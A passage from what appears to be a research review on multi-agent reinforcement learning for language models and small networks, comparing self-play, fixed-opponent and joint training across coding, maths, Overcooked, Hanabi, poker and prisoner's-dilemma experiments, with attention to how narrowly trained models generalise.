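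In the coding experiments, one small model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without communicating. On problems suited to this division of work, the untrained pair passed 40.1 per cent of the tests and the trained pair passed 71.2 per cent. A trained single model with about as many weights as the pair passed 66.7 per cent. When the trained pair could revise its code after seeing error reports, it passed 75.0 per cent. The advantage was less clear on a standard set of programming problems, where the pair passed 61.6 per cent in one turn and an untrained single model passed 64.8 per cent.

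The gains in writing were larger but harder to interpret. Two models summarised the same post, one briefly and one in detail. Training raised their reward from 23.2 to 94.5 per cent of the maximum. But the reward measured the lengths of the summaries, their shared vocabulary and their use of linking words, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better summary.

The coding models developed several ways to share the work. Sometimes the helper function solved the main problem and the main function added a backup. Other times the main function split the problem into parts and used the helper for one of them. A model that has learned to expect one arrangement might do badly with a helper from another training run, much like an RL agent whose partner follows an unfamiliar convention. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the models with the partners they had trained with, so their results only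 cover established teams.

MAGRPO also omits a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. The researchers left it out so the models could change more freely, but the penalty also guards against losing general skills.

### Learning to cooperate or just getting better at the task

A team can improve because its members learn to work together or because each becomes better at the task. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, tried to separate these effects. They trained 36 systems to solve maths or coding problems, using Qwen3 models of three sizes and three ways of organising the work:

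- A generator writes an answer, and an evaluator can send it back for revision.
- Three voters answer separately, and an aggregator produces the final answer.
- A planner gives three workers a plan, and another model writes the final answer from their solutions.

In half the systems, all the roles shared one set of trained weights, and in the other half, each type of role had its own. The researchers also trained a single model by reinforcement learning and put copies of it in every role. If the jointly trained team does no better than these copies, it has gained little from joint training.

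Joint training improved all 36 systems, but in the voting and planning systems, copies of a single model trained alone did at least as well as the jointly trained team. Only the generator and evaluator with separate weights did better than the copies, in maths at all three model sizes and in coding at the two smaller ones. With the middle-sized model, joint training raised the pair's accuracy in maths from 28.7 to 57.6 per cent, while the model trained alone scored 49.9 per cent with one answer.

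The generator and evaluator had learned a rather specialised form of cooperation. Each response in the maths tests had a length limit, and the evaluator learned to send back answers that the limit had cut off. The generator learned to finish them in later turns. With the middle-sized model, the evaluator accepted only 73 of 756 unfinished wrong answers, but it sent back only 2 of the 99 complete wrong answers.

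This strategy works well under a length limit, but the evaluator would contribute much less if answers rarely reached that limit. At the two larger sizes, letting the single model write a longer response closed most of the gap. The pair had adapted to each other and to the rules of their workflow, as self-play RL agents adapt to each other and to a single kitchen.

Some systems also became less accurate when training continued past their peak accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found the same decline in a model trained alone in one role, so teamwork was not the cause. In the voting system, combining three weight updates into one at each training step delayed the decline, so some of the harm from reinforcement learning may come from the training settings. The researchers trained each system only once and used no tasks that required acting in an environment, so the results may not hold for cooperative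 games.

A team can also learn from experience without changing any weights. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a record of the game and describes how each agent helped or harmed the team. Further language-model calls use these comments to revise each agent's instructions. After five rounds of revision, the average reward in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen was 148.9, compared with 73.3 for agents with a fixed prompt to reason step by step. This kind of learning can't overwrite pretrained knowledge, but the new instructions may work only in the kitchen where they were developed.

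### Pretrained models can become narrow again

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test of narrow practice. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on simple games. Some versions played against copies of themselves, which improved during training, while others played against a fixed expert. The starting model and the games were the same, so this comparison mostly isolates the effect of the opponent.

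| Practice game and opponent | Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, copies | 75 | 31 | 50 | 30 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, fixed expert | 88 | 20 | 35 | 12 |
| Kuhn Poker, copies | 70 | 28 | 45 | 29 |
| Kuhn Poker, fixed expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mini Hanabi, copies | 72 | 27 | 56 | 34 |

*Normalised scores. For Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, the model moves first.*

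The model that practised Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert became better at Tic-Tac-Toe but worse at the other games in the table. The effect was much stronger for the model that practised Kuhn Poker, a simplified form of poker, against a fixed expert. It scored 76 at Kuhn Poker when moving first, close to the self-play model's 79, but zero in all five other games, including a more complex version of poker. It may have lost the ability to produce usable moves outside the game it had practised.

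Pretraining therefore doesn't protect a model from the effects of narrow training. The cross-environment cooking agents similarly lost some of their general skill after further training in a single kitchen. The models trained by self-play also learned by reinforcement learning but did much better in other games, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the failure.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in competitive games. When they trained a model against a fixed language model, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its progress on other tests levelled off. Self-play led to larger gains, raising the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent after training on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game. The same starting model reached 39.7 per cent after learning to imitate 25,000 expert games.

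The model trained by imitation and the one trained by reinforcement learning started with the same pretraining and practised the same games, but the reinforcement learning model transferred more to other tasks. If learning from rewards caused the narrowness, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because a larger language model played the expert games used for imitation, so the two models also learned from different examples.

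The self-play model's gains in new games look smaller when it is compared with a stronger baseline. It won about 72 per cent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash in three games it had not practised, while the original model won 19 per cent. But a model trained to follow instructions, without self-play, won 66 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to follow the rules and give valid answers.

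These results also don't transfer directly to cooperation. Both players can benefit from a private code in Cat & Dog or Hanabi, but not in a competitive two-player game. Self-play can therefore make a model dependent on familiar partners in cooperative games, even though it can broaden the model's skills in competitive ones.

### Varied co-players without language pretraining

If varied practice matters more than pretraining, small networks trained from scratch should also learn to adapt to different players. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested this at Google in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using small recurrent networks with a 128-number memory. VentureBeat wrongly described their method as training "an LLM agent".

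The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 2 points and the other loses 1. Each agent tries to maximise its own total, so the game has mixed motives.

In half the training games, an agent played with another learning agent. In the rest, it played against a random fixed strategy, defined by the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent wasn't told who its co-player was and had to work this out from the game so far.

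With this mixture, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they trained only with other learners, or if they received information about the co-player at the start. As with Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooking agents, training encouraged agents to identify their partners only when they could benefit from it.

Weis and colleagues traced the route to cooperation in separate experiments:

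1. An agent trained with many fixed strategies learned to identify its co-player and choose a good reply during the game.
2. A new agent learned to exploit this flexibility, steering the adaptive agent into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two agents that had learned to exploit others met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this behaviour.

The researchers trained agents with two methods, one that first learned to predict moves in 200,000 games between random fixed strategies and a standard RL algorithm that started from scratch. Both led to cooperation in the mixed group, so neither language pretraining nor the prediction stage was necessary there. But in the separate test of two exploitative agents, those trained with the standard algorithm sometimes returned to defecting.

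The experiment is good evidence that varied co-players can teach an RL agent to adapt, but the game has only two actions, and the fixed strategies all come from one simple family. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could apply the same idea to language models using GRPO, with co-players that differ in their prompts, training or policies, but the experiment did not test this.

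### How little is known about new cooperative tasks

Language models trained by reinforcement learning have rarely been tested on new cooperative games. Yuan and colleagues' main example is Simple Hanabi, a harder version of the Mini Hanabi used to train some of their models. A model trained on all three practice games improved by 22.9 per cent on Simple Hanabi. But the model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, a competitive game, scored 30, close to the 34 scored by the model trained on Mini Hanabi. Much of the skill needed for Simple Hanabi apparently did not come from training on cooperation.

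The same problem appears outside games. Yuan and colleagues put their trained models into AutoGen, a system in which language models solve problems through conversation. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 79.1 to 82.2 per cent for the model trained on all three games. The models trained only on Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game, and only on Kuhn Poker, a competitive one, both scored 81.5, so cooperative practice was no more useful here than competitive practice. The largest gain, 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition, was three more correct answers out of 30.

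Ramesh and colleagues ran a better test by using a different game. They trained another four-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on Hanabi by reinforcement learning, then tested it in a group guessing game. Ten agents had up to 50 rounds to reach a target. They couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the group was too high or too low. In each of two repetitions, the trained model won at least 20 more of the 200 games than the original model. It also did no worse at mathematics.

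This is the most direct evidence that practice in one cooperative game can improve a language model's performance in another. The guessing game has no hints to interpret, though, so agents can succeed at it without sharing Hanabi conventions.

Standard rewards may also leave models poorly prepared for a partner's mistakes. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives an example with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. A group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. It should turn over the U and the 9. If a partner suggests turning over the 8, a good collaborator should reject the advice, because nothing on its back could break the rule.

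Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that a model trained to be optimal in the ordinary version of a task is generally not optimal when it must judge such suggestions, unless the reward already accounts for their influence. Their solution still uses reinforcement learning, but it penalises the model when its response differs greatly from the one it would give if told that the suggestion won't help. The task reward still encourages the model to accept advice that leads to a better answer. On average, the method helped groups reach a shared understanding in the card task and a weighing task.

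There is especially little evidence on unfamiliar partners. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on Hanabi only in self-play, so two models from separate training runs might still misread each other's hints. A direct test would be to train several copies of one language model separately in a cooperative game, then pair them in that game and in a new one. Repeating the experiment with the same network starting from random weights would show how much pretraining contributes.
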